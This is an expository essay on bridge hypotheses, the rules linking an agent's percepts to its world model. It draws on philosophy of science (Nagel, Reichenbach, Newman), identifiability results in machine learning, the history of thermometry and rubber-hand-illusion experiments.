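In philosophy of science, the best-known bridge principles connect two theories. Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that one theory reduces to another when two conditions are met. Connectability requires that any term found only in the reduced theory be linked to terms in the reducing theory, by what philosophers now call bridge laws. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from those of the reducing theory with the help of these links.

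The standard example is the reduction of the gas laws to mechanics, which Marko Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, works through in detail. A gas consists of $n$ particles of mass $m$ in a container of volume $V$, bouncing off the walls without losing energy. Their impacts produce a pressure $p$. Since no direction is special, a third of the average squared speed belongs to each of the three dimensions, so

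$$p=\frac{mn}{3V}\langle v^2\rangle .$$

The kinetic energy of a particle is $mv^2/2$, so this becomes $pV=\tfrac{2n}{3}\langle E\rangle$, where $\langle E\rangle$ is the mean kinetic energy. Temperature has not yet come into it, and mechanics has no such term. It enters through the bridge law

$$T=\frac{2}{3k}\langle E\rangle ,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting gives $pV=nkT$, the law that connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. At 300 kelvin, a warm day, the bridge law puts the mean energy of a particle at about $6.2\times10^{-21}$ joules.

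A parallel between temperature and mean kinetic energy supports the bridge law linking them. If a movable piston separates two gases, the particles on each side jostle it until their mean kinetic energies are equal, just as two bodies left in contact reach equal temperatures. The constant $2/3k$ only adjusts the scale.

Often the derived law is only close to the old one. Kenneth Schaffner allowed for this in 1967 by requiring the derivation of a corrected version of the old theory. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends an account of reduction that combines both ideas. A scientist first derives a special case of the fundamental theory using auxiliary assumptions, then replaces its terms using bridge laws, and finally shows that the result is strongly analogous to the old theory. This means that the result shares the old theory's essential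 terms and fits the evidence at least as well.

On this account, as Tešić describes it, bridge laws are factual claims, and two scientists may have different degrees of confidence in the same one. This comes close to a bridge hypothesis. Reduction also lets evidence for one theory support the other, so an experiment that supports statistical mechanics also supports thermodynamics, and the reverse. In 2011 the three philosophers modelled this with a network of probabilities. Tešić found that, even in this textbook case, the probabilities they had assigned to the bridge law had consequences that contradicted their account of reduction, and proposed different probabilities. In *Against Rigour*, Franklin (2026) argues that philosophers of physics would do better with informal standards of reduction, because the pursuit of rigour has distracted them from the questions they set out to answer. Designers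 of a machine can't follow this advice, since the machine needs an exact rule to calculate a likelihood.

Nagel's bridge laws connect one description of the world with another, such as temperature with kinetic energy. Neither is a percept, so a robot that knew these laws would still need a bridge rule relating its thermometer's readings to its world model.

### Multiple realisation

In 1974 Jerry Fodor argued that most sciences could not meet Nagel's conditions. In one of his examples, from economics, people can pay with banknotes, strings of shells or a signed cheque, and these events share no physically interesting property. A bridge law for "payment" would have to link it to an open-ended list of physical events joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list could be a kind that appears in physical laws. Philosophers of mind use the same argument about mental states. The *Internet Encyclopedia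 of Philosophy* entry on multiple realizability gives the example of pain, which might correspond to one physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot.

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues deny that this or any other familiar objection refutes Nagel. They argue that the difficulties either disappear on inspection or turn out to be substantive philosophical questions. The argument from multiple realisation assumes that a reduction must identify each higher-level kind with one physical kind, but their bridge laws need only state correlations that in fact hold. Temperature can therefore correspond to mean kinetic energy in a thin gas and to something else in a box of radiation, which has no molecules.

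This reply may break the higher-level theory into pieces, with one psychology for humans and another for Martians. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, raise this objection to the local reductions that David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed. They instead divide each functional kind into sub-types, one for each way of realising it, so that physical and functional descriptions match while keeping the general kind.

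How much of this matters to a robot depends on what it needs to predict. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Elliott Sober, 1999) separates two claims that the argument is used against: that lower-level science can in principle explain every event that higher-level science explains, and that it can explain every higher-level law. A robot that only needs to predict its next percept doesn't need either claim to be true. It has one body, made of one kind of hardware, so it needs only one item from Fodor's list.

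But the robot will need another item if its owners move its software to different hardware, and several more if it wants to predict other machines. Each added item makes the list less probable under a simplicity prior. Suppose that a rule for each of four kinds of hardware takes 50 bits, and that one rule in terms of what the hardware does takes 120 bits and covers all four. The separate rules take 200 bits together, so the general rule starts out $2^{80}$ times more probable. Fodor's objection is then a reason to prefer functional bridges. To use one, the robot needs a criterion for which physical systems perform the function, and almost anything might qualify under a loose criterion.

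### Brute laws or identities

Even a complete list of which brain states go with which sensations would leave open why they go together. In a 1958 essay, the philosopher Herbert Feigl called laws linking the two "nomological danglers", because they would be attached to the network of scientific laws without supporting any other part of it. J. J. C. Smart took up the phrase in 1959. He wrote that such laws would be "like nothing so far known in science", because the basic laws of physics connect simple things with each other, whereas a basic law of sensation would have to connect something simple with an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. He proposed instead that a sensation just is a brain process, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, there is no further law to explain.

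David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, argued in 1995 that experience cannot be derived from physics, so science should add basic psychophysical laws, much as nineteenth-century physicists accepted electric charge as basic when they could not explain it mechanically. Under one of his candidate laws, two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Some critics objected that calling experience basic does not explain it. Soleiman (2015), in *Adjusting our epistemic expectations*, replies that this misreads the proposal, because the laws are supposed to provide the explanation.

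Chalmers addresses Smart's alternative in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to 26 commentaries. Other scientific identities follow from lower-level facts. Anyone who knows enough about how H₂O molecules behave, and about the stuff in lakes, can work out that the stuff is H₂O. If nobody can work out in this way that a certain brain process is an experience of red, the identity is an extra assumption about the world and plays the same role as a basic law. Smart's followers say that an identity that cannot be derived needs no explanation, because it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. Chalmers holds that such an identity does need explaining, and that saying one thing "is" the other doesn't explain it.

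A reasoner that wants to predict its percepts can leave open whether the link between physical states and percepts is a basic law or an identity. The probability of each percept given each physical state is the same either way, so no percept can be evidence for one view over the other. A program that computes the predictions contains the same mapping in both cases, so the choice need not make the program longer.

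A machine's bridge hypotheses also commit us to less, because designers can define its percepts by their function, as the data that update its beliefs. The claim that a high voltage in a certain memory cell is a 1 is then a claim about hardware, which an engineer can check without deciding whether the machine feels anything. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the hard problem arises from a particular method by which the brain processes sensory input, and that any agent using this method would probably find consciousness puzzling, even in a purely physical world. If he is right, a robot might insist that its percepts are something beyond its circuits, but this would be no evidence that they are. A functional bridge doesn't show that the robot lacks experience, but it lets the robot learn about the world before anyone has settled whether it has any.

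### Testing a theory when reports are assumed

Researchers who want a theory of human consciousness cannot define the problem away like this, and they have trouble testing their bridges. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, formalise the usual experiment. Measuring a physical system produces a set of data $o$. Part of it, such as a brain scan, goes into the theory, which returns a set of possible experiences, $\mathrm{pred}(o)$. From another part, such as a spoken report or a button press, the experimenter infers an experience, $\mathrm{inf}(o)$. The theory fails the test if $\mathrm{inf}(o)$ is not in $\mathrm{pred}(o)$. The experimenter therefore tests the theory's bridge from physical data to experience by assuming a second bridge, from reports or behaviour to experience.

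Suppose that a system's internal workings can vary while its reports stay the same. Then there is a second system that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The experimenter infers the same experience for both, so at least one prediction fails. Integrated information theory, for instance, assigns no consciousness to a network in which signals run only forwards, and some to a network with loops. For any network with loops, an engineer can build a forward-only network with the same outputs. If both report seeing a red square, the theory implies that the forward-only one sees nothing. Kleiner and Hoel prove that the same problem arises for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions. If the data about a system's internal workings and the data from its reports are independent, either the theory is already false or every inference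 from reports is wrong.

A theorist could avoid this by tying consciousness to what the system can report, so that the reports determine the prediction. But then no conceivable data could create a new mismatch, and Kleiner and Hoel prove in their second theorem that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

They compare consciousness with temperature to explain why the same argument does not undermine physics. Particle motion provides one set of data and temperature, through its effect on a thermometer, provides another, whereas a brain scan and a report both come from the brain's physical state. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because if temperature is a function of mean kinetic energy, the particles determine the thermometer's reading too. Physicists were better off because they could check many instruments and laws against each other and correct their thermometers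 and their theory of heat together.

According to Kleiner and Hoel, testing only humans would not be enough to escape the argument. It would mean that animal behaviour is no evidence of consciousness, and even in a human brain an experimenter may be able to change the internal activity without changing the reports. They think there may be a way out if predictions and reports depend on each other only loosely, though they knew of no theory or method that met this condition. Natesh Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, disputes the argument's scope and sets out to prove that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the argument to artificial systems, arguing that a language model is so close to simpler systems with the same inputs and outputs that no testable and non-trivial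 theory could count it as conscious.

The robot avoids the dilemma because it receives each pixel directly and does not have to infer its percepts from its reports. A bridge rule that made the pixel improbable becomes less credible. An engineer who sees only what the robot prints faces the same dilemma as the experimenter, because another program could print the same words while storing its data differently. The engineer can resolve it by opening the machine and tracing which memory cells the learning algorithm reads.

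## Learning the bridge and the physics from the same data

A learner rarely has an engineer at hand to open it up. It has a stream of percepts, from which it must work out both what the world is like and how the world produces the stream. Neither answer forecasts any percepts without the other, so the learner updates on pairs. If $h$ is a physical hypothesis, $b$ a bridge rule, $d$ all the percepts so far and $\ell$ the description length in bits, then

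$$P(h,b\mid d)\;\propto\;2^{-(\ell(h)+\ell(b))}\,P(d\mid h,b).$$

The power of two is the simplicity prior, which makes a pair less probable the greater its combined length. The factor $P(d\mid h,b)$ is the same sum over world states as before, extended to the whole sequence of data. The sign $\propto$ means that the learner still has to divide by the total for all pairs. The length $\ell(b)$ counts only the bits needed to specify the bridge given the physics, because a rule about tiles makes no sense in a world without tiles. The learner finds the probability of a physical hypothesis on its own by adding up the results for every bridge that could go with it.

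### What a bridge bit should cost

Cai, the agent in the grid of nine tiles, has two hypotheses that fit its first four runs of colours. Hypothesis A has complicated laws and a simple colour code, while Hypothesis B has a single simple law and a code with an exception. Suppose that A takes 30 bits of physics and 6 of bridge, and that B takes 12 and 20 (the figures are invented). Both fit the data perfectly, so only their lengths affect which is more probable. A totals 36 bits and B totals 32, so B is 16 times more probable. If the designer counts every bridge bit double, A comes to 42 bits and B to 52, which makes A 1,024 times more probable. The two are equally probable when each bridge bit counts as 9/7, or about 1.29, bits of physics, and A is more probable at any higher weight.

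New data can overturn either verdict. Suppose that Cai misperceives 2% of colours, split equally between the two wrong ones. For the fifth run, A forecasts CYCM and B forecasts CMCM. If Cai sees CMCM, A is wrong in one place, where it gave the observed colour a probability of 0.01 and B gave it 0.98. This factor of 98 cuts A's lead from 1,024 to about 10. Both hypotheses forecast CYYY for the sixth run, but in the seventh they disagree as they did in the fifth, and a second CMCM puts B ahead by 9 to 1. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* expresses the hope that a well-built learner will correct its mistaken bridges by a quick Bayesian update like this. The hope is reasonable when the rival pairs make different forecasts, but if their forecasts are the same, the prior odds never change and the machine's beliefs depend on the weights its designer chose.

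Bensinger described two ways for this choice to go wrong. If complicated bridges are penalized too little, a learner can believe that the universe consists of a single apricot and that each of its atoms has its own bridge to some complex experience. If they are penalized too much, the learner will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its percepts, because the bridge then only has to link each object to the experience of it.

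The crude form of the apricot is not a great danger. A separate rule for each colour Cai has seen takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so a run of four takes 6.3 bits. Hypothesis B takes 32 bits however many runs there are, while the list takes only 25 bits after four runs but 38 after six. The list also doesn't predict the next run.

A more sophisticated version of the apricot hypothesis puts B's law and colour code in the bridge, which computes the colours itself and uses the apricot only to keep time. A more sophisticated version of the hypothesis that copies the percepts has B's whole calculation as its "physics", with the resulting colours as its only objects. Suppose the total length of each is two bits more than B's.

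| | Physics | Bridge | Total | Total, bridge bits doubled | Total, bridge bits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 30 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 33 |
| Hypothesis B | 12 | 20 | 32 | 52 | 22 |
| Apricot | 2 | 32 | 34 | 66 | 18 |
| Copy of the percepts | 33 | 1 | 34 | 35 | 33.5 |

The apricot, the copy and B agree on every forecast, so no percept can be evidence for one over another. If bridge bits and physics bits have equal weight, B leads each of the other two by only 4 to 1. Doubling the weight of bridge bits puts the copy ahead, although it looked like a way to favour A, and halving it puts the apricot ahead. Under any unequal weighting, a learner scores better by moving bits to the side with the lower weight until none are left on the other.

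A complexity penalty therefore isn't enough, and a designer also has to restrict which bridges or worlds are allowed. One restriction is to allow only bridges that a very small machine can compute, which excludes the clever apricot because its bridge does all the computation. But a short law can describe a world that runs every possible computer program in turn, and the bridge would then only have to locate the right program. That takes about as many bits as the program itself, so the total is about the same as before. The table suggests why reasonable priors for bridges are hard to find.

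### Different worlds behind the same percepts

Anyone can manufacture a rival that fits equally well. Let $\pi$ be a relabelling that replaces each state $s$ of the world by another state $\pi(s)$, one for one. Apply it to the starting state, and define new laws $h'$ and a new bridge $b'$ by

$$P(\pi(s')\mid \pi(s),h')=P(s'\mid s,h),\qquad P(e\mid \pi(s),b')=P(e\mid s,b).$$

Every history of the old world now has a counterpart in the new one, with the same probability and the same percepts. The learner therefore gets the same likelihood for any data when it sums over the histories of either world.

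If we swap the words "white" and "grey" in Hypothesis B, its law that adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades stays the same. The bridge now maps grey to yellow and white to magenta, and a white tile to the north looks black. In the fifth run, the western, northern and eastern tiles are white instead of grey, but the forecast is still CMCM. Most people would call this the same hypothesis in other words.

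That is harder to say about a relabelling that exchanges the two shades only in odd-numbered runs. Under the new law, adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, and then every grey or white tile flips to the other shade. A white tile surrounded by white tiles, which stays white in B's world, now flickers for ever, but Cai would see the same colours because the colour code also alternates from run to run. If the flickering version needs 15 extra bits, it starts out 32,768 times less probable than B. That ratio will never change, because both hypotheses predict the same observations.

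In 1928, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made this freedom central to his account of space. Measuring a distance requires an assumption about how measuring rods behave when people move them. Reichenbach called such an assumption a coordinative definition, a bridge rule that scientists adopt by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* explains the term as a physical procedure for determining a quantity's value.

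Suppose surveyors live on a large sphere and have never seen it from outside. They mark out a circle whose points all lie a quarter of the way round the sphere from the circle's centre. On a flat surface the circumference would be 6.28 times the radius, but they find that it is only 4 times the radius. They can conclude that their surface is curved, or they can insist that it is flat and that any rod at that distance grows by 57% when they lay it along the circle.

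If only copper rods grew, a wooden rod would reveal the effect. Reichenbach called such an influence differential because, like heat, it affects different materials differently. A universal force affects all materials alike, and nothing can shield against it. *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited* (2023) quotes a passage in which he imagines that all materials expand equally when heated, so that a field of heat could not be distinguished from the geometry of space. From cases like this he drew the conclusion known as theorem θ, that any geometry can be the actual one, given a suitable universal force. He considered theories that combine different geometries with different universal forces in this way to be "equivalent descriptions" that differed only in words. He had changed his mind since 1920, when he thought general relativity refuted the idea that geometry is a matter of convention.

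How freely one can choose a geometry depends on which compensating forces one admits. In *The Geometry of Conventionality* (2013), Weatherall and Manchak admit only forces that act on bodies in the way forces act elsewhere in physics. They prove that a suitable force always exists in Newtonian gravity. In general relativity, they prove that none exists for a class of alternatives that keep the angles of the original geometry but stretch its lengths by different amounts in different places. In *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (2026), Mulder separates two claims that had been conflated in this debate. The proof refutes the claim that any geometry can replace any other, provided the forces are of the standard kind. The claim that each geometry has at least one rival survives, although the room for rivals is shrinking. Critics of the proof argue for a looser notion of force, which leaves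 more freedom to choose a geometry. A designer faces a similar choice about bridges. If any conceivable bridge may compensate for a change in the world model, the agent can learn very little about the world from its percepts, and each restriction on bridges lets it learn more.

The extreme case came up in the same year, in a dispute about perception. Bertrand Russell had argued that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. For example, they can know that the causes of musical notes form a series corresponding to pitch, but not what those causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this amounts to very little. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members correspond to related members. Four people have a ring structure if each knows exactly two of the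 others. A spoon, a river, a Tuesday and a tax form the same ring under a relation defined by listing the pairs spoon and river, river and Tuesday, Tuesday and tax, and tax and spoon. So the claim that some relation gives the world a particular structure is true of any world with the right number of things in it.

*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) extends the point to whole scientific theories. If a theory claims only that some unobserved things and relations exist that fit its equations, it is true whenever it gets the observations right and the number of unobserved things is suitable. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, replies that this depends on how one reads Russell. Knowing the actual pattern of relations in the world is far from trivial, even without knowing which objects stand in them. *Understanding Russell's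 Response to Newman* answers the objection with Russell's own view that people perceive some relations directly, which ties the structure to those relations.

A learner that believed only "some bridge connects my percepts to this world" would face the problem Newman described, since anything with enough states would satisfy that belief. The joint update avoids this problem because it considers specific bridges and penalizes each according to the length of its description. Cai's grid has $3^9=19{,}683$ possible states. Describing an arbitrary relabelling of them takes about 252,000 bits, while describing a swap of two shades takes only a few. But the programming language in which the machine writes its hypotheses determines which relations have short descriptions, so the designers, by choosing that language, supply what Russell hoped to get from perception.

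### When statistics can recover the world

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the observations the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the curve's mean divided by its standard deviation. It is 69% when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, and also when they are 5 and 10, so these two settings can't be told apart from any number of tosses.

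Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that several hidden sources $s$ vary independently of one another and that an unknown function $f$ mixes them. The analyst sees only $x=f(s)$. The distribution of the sources corresponds to the physics, and $f$ corresponds to the bridge. For example, $s$ might be the voices of two speakers and $x$ the signals from two microphones, each of which picks up a weighted sum of the voices.

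If the mixing is linear, whether the analyst can recover the sources depends on how their values are distributed. When both sources follow bell curves of the same width, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. The analyst can rotate the sources and undo the rotation in the mixing without changing the data, so the data can't identify the original sources. When both sources are spread evenly between two limits, the plot is a square, and rotating it generally makes the two quantities dependent. The analyst can then recover the sources, except for their order, sign and scale.

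Once the mixing can be nonlinear, the shapes of the sources' distributions are no longer enough to identify the sources. The mathematician Georges Darmois gave a construction in 1952 that shows why. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. A third of tall people are below the 33rd percentile, and so are a third of short people, so the percentile carries no information about height. Height and percentile are therefore two independent sources that together reproduce the data exactly. The same construction works starting from weight, with a percentile for height among people of the same weight, or from almost any blend of the two, so the analyst cannot use independence to tell which pair is the real one.

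Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result about machine learning. The methods they studied look at unlabelled images and try to find a "disentangled" description, in which each number stands for one feature, such as an object's position or colour. The methods assume that nature first draws hidden features $z$ and then draws an image $x$ given $z$, so that

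$$P(x)=\int P(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

This is the likelihood of a bridge hypothesis in different notation. The theorem assumes two or more independent features. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$, but $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. A second model can use $f(z)$ as its features and adjust the rule for generating images to compensate, so that it gives every image the same probability as the first model does. Images alone can't determine which model is true, so any description learned only from them must mix together the features of at least one model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

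Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without access to the true features. They left open the possibility that the task can be solved, because the theorem covers arbitrary models and real images may have structure that favours the right description. A learner would then need built-in preferences that match this structure. The simplicity prior over pairs is one such preference, since a scrambled description will usually need a longer rule for turning features into images.

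The theorem also treats images as separate draws in no particular order, whereas a world with laws produces a sequence. Hyvärinen and Morioka used this in 2016 to prove that nonlinear ICA can succeed. Suppose that a recording falls into known segments, and that the sources behave differently from segment to segment while the mixing stays the same. With $s=f^{-1}(x)$, the log-probability of an observation in segment $\tau$ is

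$$\log p_\tau(x)=\sum_i\big[a_i(s_i)+\theta_{\tau,i}\,q_i(s_i)\big]+\log|\det J(x)|,$$

where $a_i$ and $q_i$ are fixed functions that describe source $i$, $\theta_{\tau,i}$ is its setting in that segment, and $J$ records how $f^{-1}$ stretches and squeezes space near $x$. Only $\theta$ depends on the segment. Subtracting the equation for segment 0 removes $a_i$ and the troublesome $J$ and leaves

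$$\sum_i(\theta_{\tau,i}-\theta_{0,i})\,q_i(s_i).$$

Any other model that fits every segment must give the same differences. If there are more segments than sources, and the sources vary enough across segments, these equations determine the $q_i(s_i)$ up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can undo. The result requires the bridge to stay fixed while the world changes. If the robot's camera drifted at the same time as the scene, the subtraction would no longer remove $J$.

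Later theorems get the necessary variation from other sources. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists methods that use interventions on the hidden variables, order in time, several simultaneous views of the same scene, layers of hidden variables, or limits on how hidden variables may cause one another. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) finds that many of them require the distribution of the hidden variables to vary enough. Another approach restricts $f$ itself, but the restriction can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if $f$ has to preserve all small lengths and angles, it can only combine rotations, reflections and shifts, which makes the problem linear again.

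All these theorems have conditions that an embedded reasoner may be unable to check. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) notes that many of them make assumptions about interventions that may be too restrictive in practice. Some require each intervention to change a single hidden variable. A robot that pushes a cup changes the cup's position, its shadow and perhaps the level of the coffee, but it can't tell how many hidden variables it has changed until it has a good model of the world.

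When the sources are independent and each varies over time in a suitably regular way, a theorem guarantees that the analyst can recover them, but only up to order, sign and a monotonic rescaling. So the analyst can tell whether a hidden quantity moved in the same direction twice, but not whether it rose or fell, or whether the two changes were equal in size.

### Thermometers and the theory of heat

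Physicists had this problem with temperature, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature*. Eighteenth-century thermometers contained mercury, alcohol or other fluids. Their makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, and divided the space between into equal steps. The instruments disagreed at other temperatures. In a comparison that NYU course notes reproduce from the book, alcohol read 44 and water read 26 when mercury read 50. Each fluid implied a different bridge rule from temperature to the length of a column.

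Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Inferring temperature from the length of a thermometer's column requires the law that connects them. Testing that law requires knowing the temperature by some other means, and every other means depends on another law of the same kind.

The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for example, should give a mixture at 50. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumes that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, and that assumption belongs to the theory of heat that the thermometers were supposed to help establish. Using their own theories of heat, Dalton argued that the mixtures were hotter than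 De Luc supposed, and Haüy argued that they were cooler. Laplace later used another such theory to argue that air was the true thermometric substance.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to assume as little as possible, requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures if their makers had used different kinds of glass, while air thermometers still agreed when Regnault varied the density of the air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that the test matters because a single situation can't have several temperatures. Passing it isn't final proof, since somebody can always think of another factor to vary. The NYU notes add that Regnault compared thermometers only up to about 340 °C and did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature.

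Regnault's test could not have established the spacing of the degrees. If two air thermometers always agree, they will still agree after someone stretches both scales in the same way. Like the ICA theorems, the test excludes bad bridges but leaves the scale undetermined up to a monotonic rescaling. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, settled the spacing with theory. He defined absolute temperature by the relation between heat and work in an ideal engine, without reference to any particular substance. An ideal gas thermometer would give this temperature exactly if a further assumption about gases, Mayer's hypothesis, were true. Thomson and James Joule tested the assumption by forcing gas through a porous plug and measuring the small change in its temperature. They had to measure the change with ordinary thermometers, whose scale was in question, and then used the result to correct that scale.

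Chang calls this epistemic iteration: scientists begin with a standard that they can't fully justify and use it to build the knowledge that improves it. In Bayesian terms, physicists confirmed the thermometer and the theory of heat together, by keeping the pair that fitted best with the simplest laws. The NYU notes list this attitude as "sophisticated conventionalism". Simplicity could pick out a good scale because a bad one would have complicated so many laws. If physicists had based their degrees on the expansion of water, even the simple rule for mixtures would have become complicated.

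Scientists also relied heavily on agreement between unrelated instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and got temperatures that others considered far too high. Chang thinks the methods that Wedgwood's critics preferred, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, were no better founded, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Such agreement is evidence of accuracy, because methods with unrelated faults would seldom be wrong by the same amount. But it can't reveal a fault that all the methods share, which is why Reichenbach's universal force has to act on every instrument alike.

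### Acting, adding sensors and looking inside

A robot can act on the world, which is the most direct way to separate hypotheses that fit passive data equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the simplest case. If two quantities follow bell curves and rise and fall together, a model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first. A robot that can change one quantity can tell the models apart by checking whether the other changes too.

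The robot in the building with forty cameras can find its own camera the same way. It decides at random, ten times, whether to cover its lens, then checks which of the forty chips in its simulation went dark exactly when it covered the lens. A chip that goes dark half the time for unrelated reasons has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten decisions. The robot learns both which chip feeds its percepts and which arm its decisions control, so here too it is updating a joint hypothesis. People wearing goggles that distort their vision also adapt faster if they can move about.

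However, the robot cannot detect every relabelling by acting. If the new laws respond to each action just as the old ones did, with the states renamed, then the forecasts agree whatever the robot does, even if it only watches. Acting eliminates the rivals that fit only because nobody had disturbed the world. To choose among the rest, the robot has to rely on its prior.

An extra sensor can separate a fault in the world from a fault in the bridge. In the earlier example, a memory cell had an 80% chance of being at high voltage and the robot misread 2% of voltages, which made the chance of a 1 equal to 0.788. A cell with a 78.8% chance of high voltage and a perfect reading gives the same 0.788, so single readings can't distinguish the two accounts. When a second circuit reads the same cell, the two readings should disagree 3.9% of the time if each circuit independently misreads 2% of voltages,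 and never if both read perfectly. A single disagreement rules out perfect reading, while a hundred pairs without one favour it by more than 50 to 1. The second circuit must not share the first one's source of error, just as a wooden rod reveals heat that a second copper rod would miss.

Examining its own hardware also lets the robot move bits from the bridge into the physics. Cai's Hypothesis B includes the exception that a grey tile to the north looks black. If Cai were a robot, there would have to be a physical cause, such as a dark film on the northern sensor. A physical hypothesis that describes the film already predicts which signal the sensor will send, so the bridge no longer needs the exception. Describing lenses, colour filters and wiring shortens the bridge in the same way, until it contains little more than which memory location the learning algorithm reads and which voltage counts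 as a 1. With so few bits left in the bridge, how heavily the designer penalized them hardly matters, provided that the film is really there. The robot can check for the film by examining the northern sensor, but it should use a different sensor to do so.

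## How brains revise the mapping from sensors to the world

People cannot inspect their own optic nerves to find out which fibre carries signals from the top left corner of the scene, but infants learn to reach for what they see, and adults relearn this when something distorts their sight. This makes brains the clearest known case of a reasoner that learns how its data correspond to the world and later revises what it learned. Researchers study the process by giving people and animals sensory data that don't fit their existing mapping.

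### The rubber hand illusion

In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen seated each of ten people with the left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber left hand in plain view. The participants watched the rubber hand while the experimenters stroked both hands with small paintbrushes, keeping the strokes in time as closely as they could. In a questionnaire after ten minutes of this, the participants reported seeming to feel the brush that they saw, as if the rubber hand had sensed the touch. Eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as if it were theirs when they described the experience in their own words.

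A second experiment measured whether the felt position of the hidden hand had moved. Before and after a longer exposure, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge below the table until it seemed to line up with the left index finger. Participants whose real and rubber hands were stroked in time stopped 23 mm nearer to the rubber hand than before. A control group, for whom the strokes were slightly out of step, stopped 13 mm farther from it than before. The first group reported the illusion for 42% of the exposure and the control group for 7%.

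In the rubber hand illusion, the participant's brain locates the hand based partly on whether it treats the seen and felt strokes as the same events. The robot in the building with forty cameras identified its own camera from similar evidence, a match in timing that would be unlikely by chance. In the illusion, the experimenters create this match deliberately.

### One cause or two

Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Let $C=1$ mean that sight and touch have one cause, a single hand, and $C=2$ that they have two. Let $x$ stand for the signals, which are where the hand looks and feels to be and when the strokes look and feel to happen. If $p$ is the prior probability of one cause, then

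$$P(C=1\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid C=1)\,p}{P(x\mid C=1)\,p+P(x\mid C=2)\,(1-p)}.$$

A single cause is more probable when the signals agree more closely in place and time. In simulations, the illusion appeared when the strokes coincided and vanished when they were half a second or more apart. It also faded as the distance between the hands approached 30 cm, close to the 27.5 cm limit found in an earlier experiment. The same kind of model applies to ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) reports that sight gradually loses its influence on where a sound seems to come from as the sight and sound move apart, which would not happen if the brain always merged them.

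Contrary to the common view of the illusion, the model also predicted that people should feel that the rubber hand is their own without any stroking, if the real and rubber hands are close enough and their sense of limb position is vague enough. Samad and colleagues asked 63 people about the rubber hand before any stroking, and 73% rated it as their own. In a second experiment, an experimenter pretended to cut the rubber finger with scissors. Participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal, increased more than when the experimenter threatened an empty spot on the table or a rubber arm hanging out of reach.

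These simulations used values the researchers had chosen, including a prior of one half, so they could not show whether the formula describes any particular person. Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, fitted a version of the formula to individuals. They recruited 18 people and kept the 15 who clearly felt the illusion in a first test, since roughly a fifth to a quarter of people don't. Robots tapped the rubber index finger and the hidden one six times in 12 seconds. The taps came together or were 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds apart, with either hand first. Augmented-reality glasses covered the scene with white specks at one of three densities, to make the taps harder to see. After each of 252 trials, the participant said whether the rubber hand had felt like their own.

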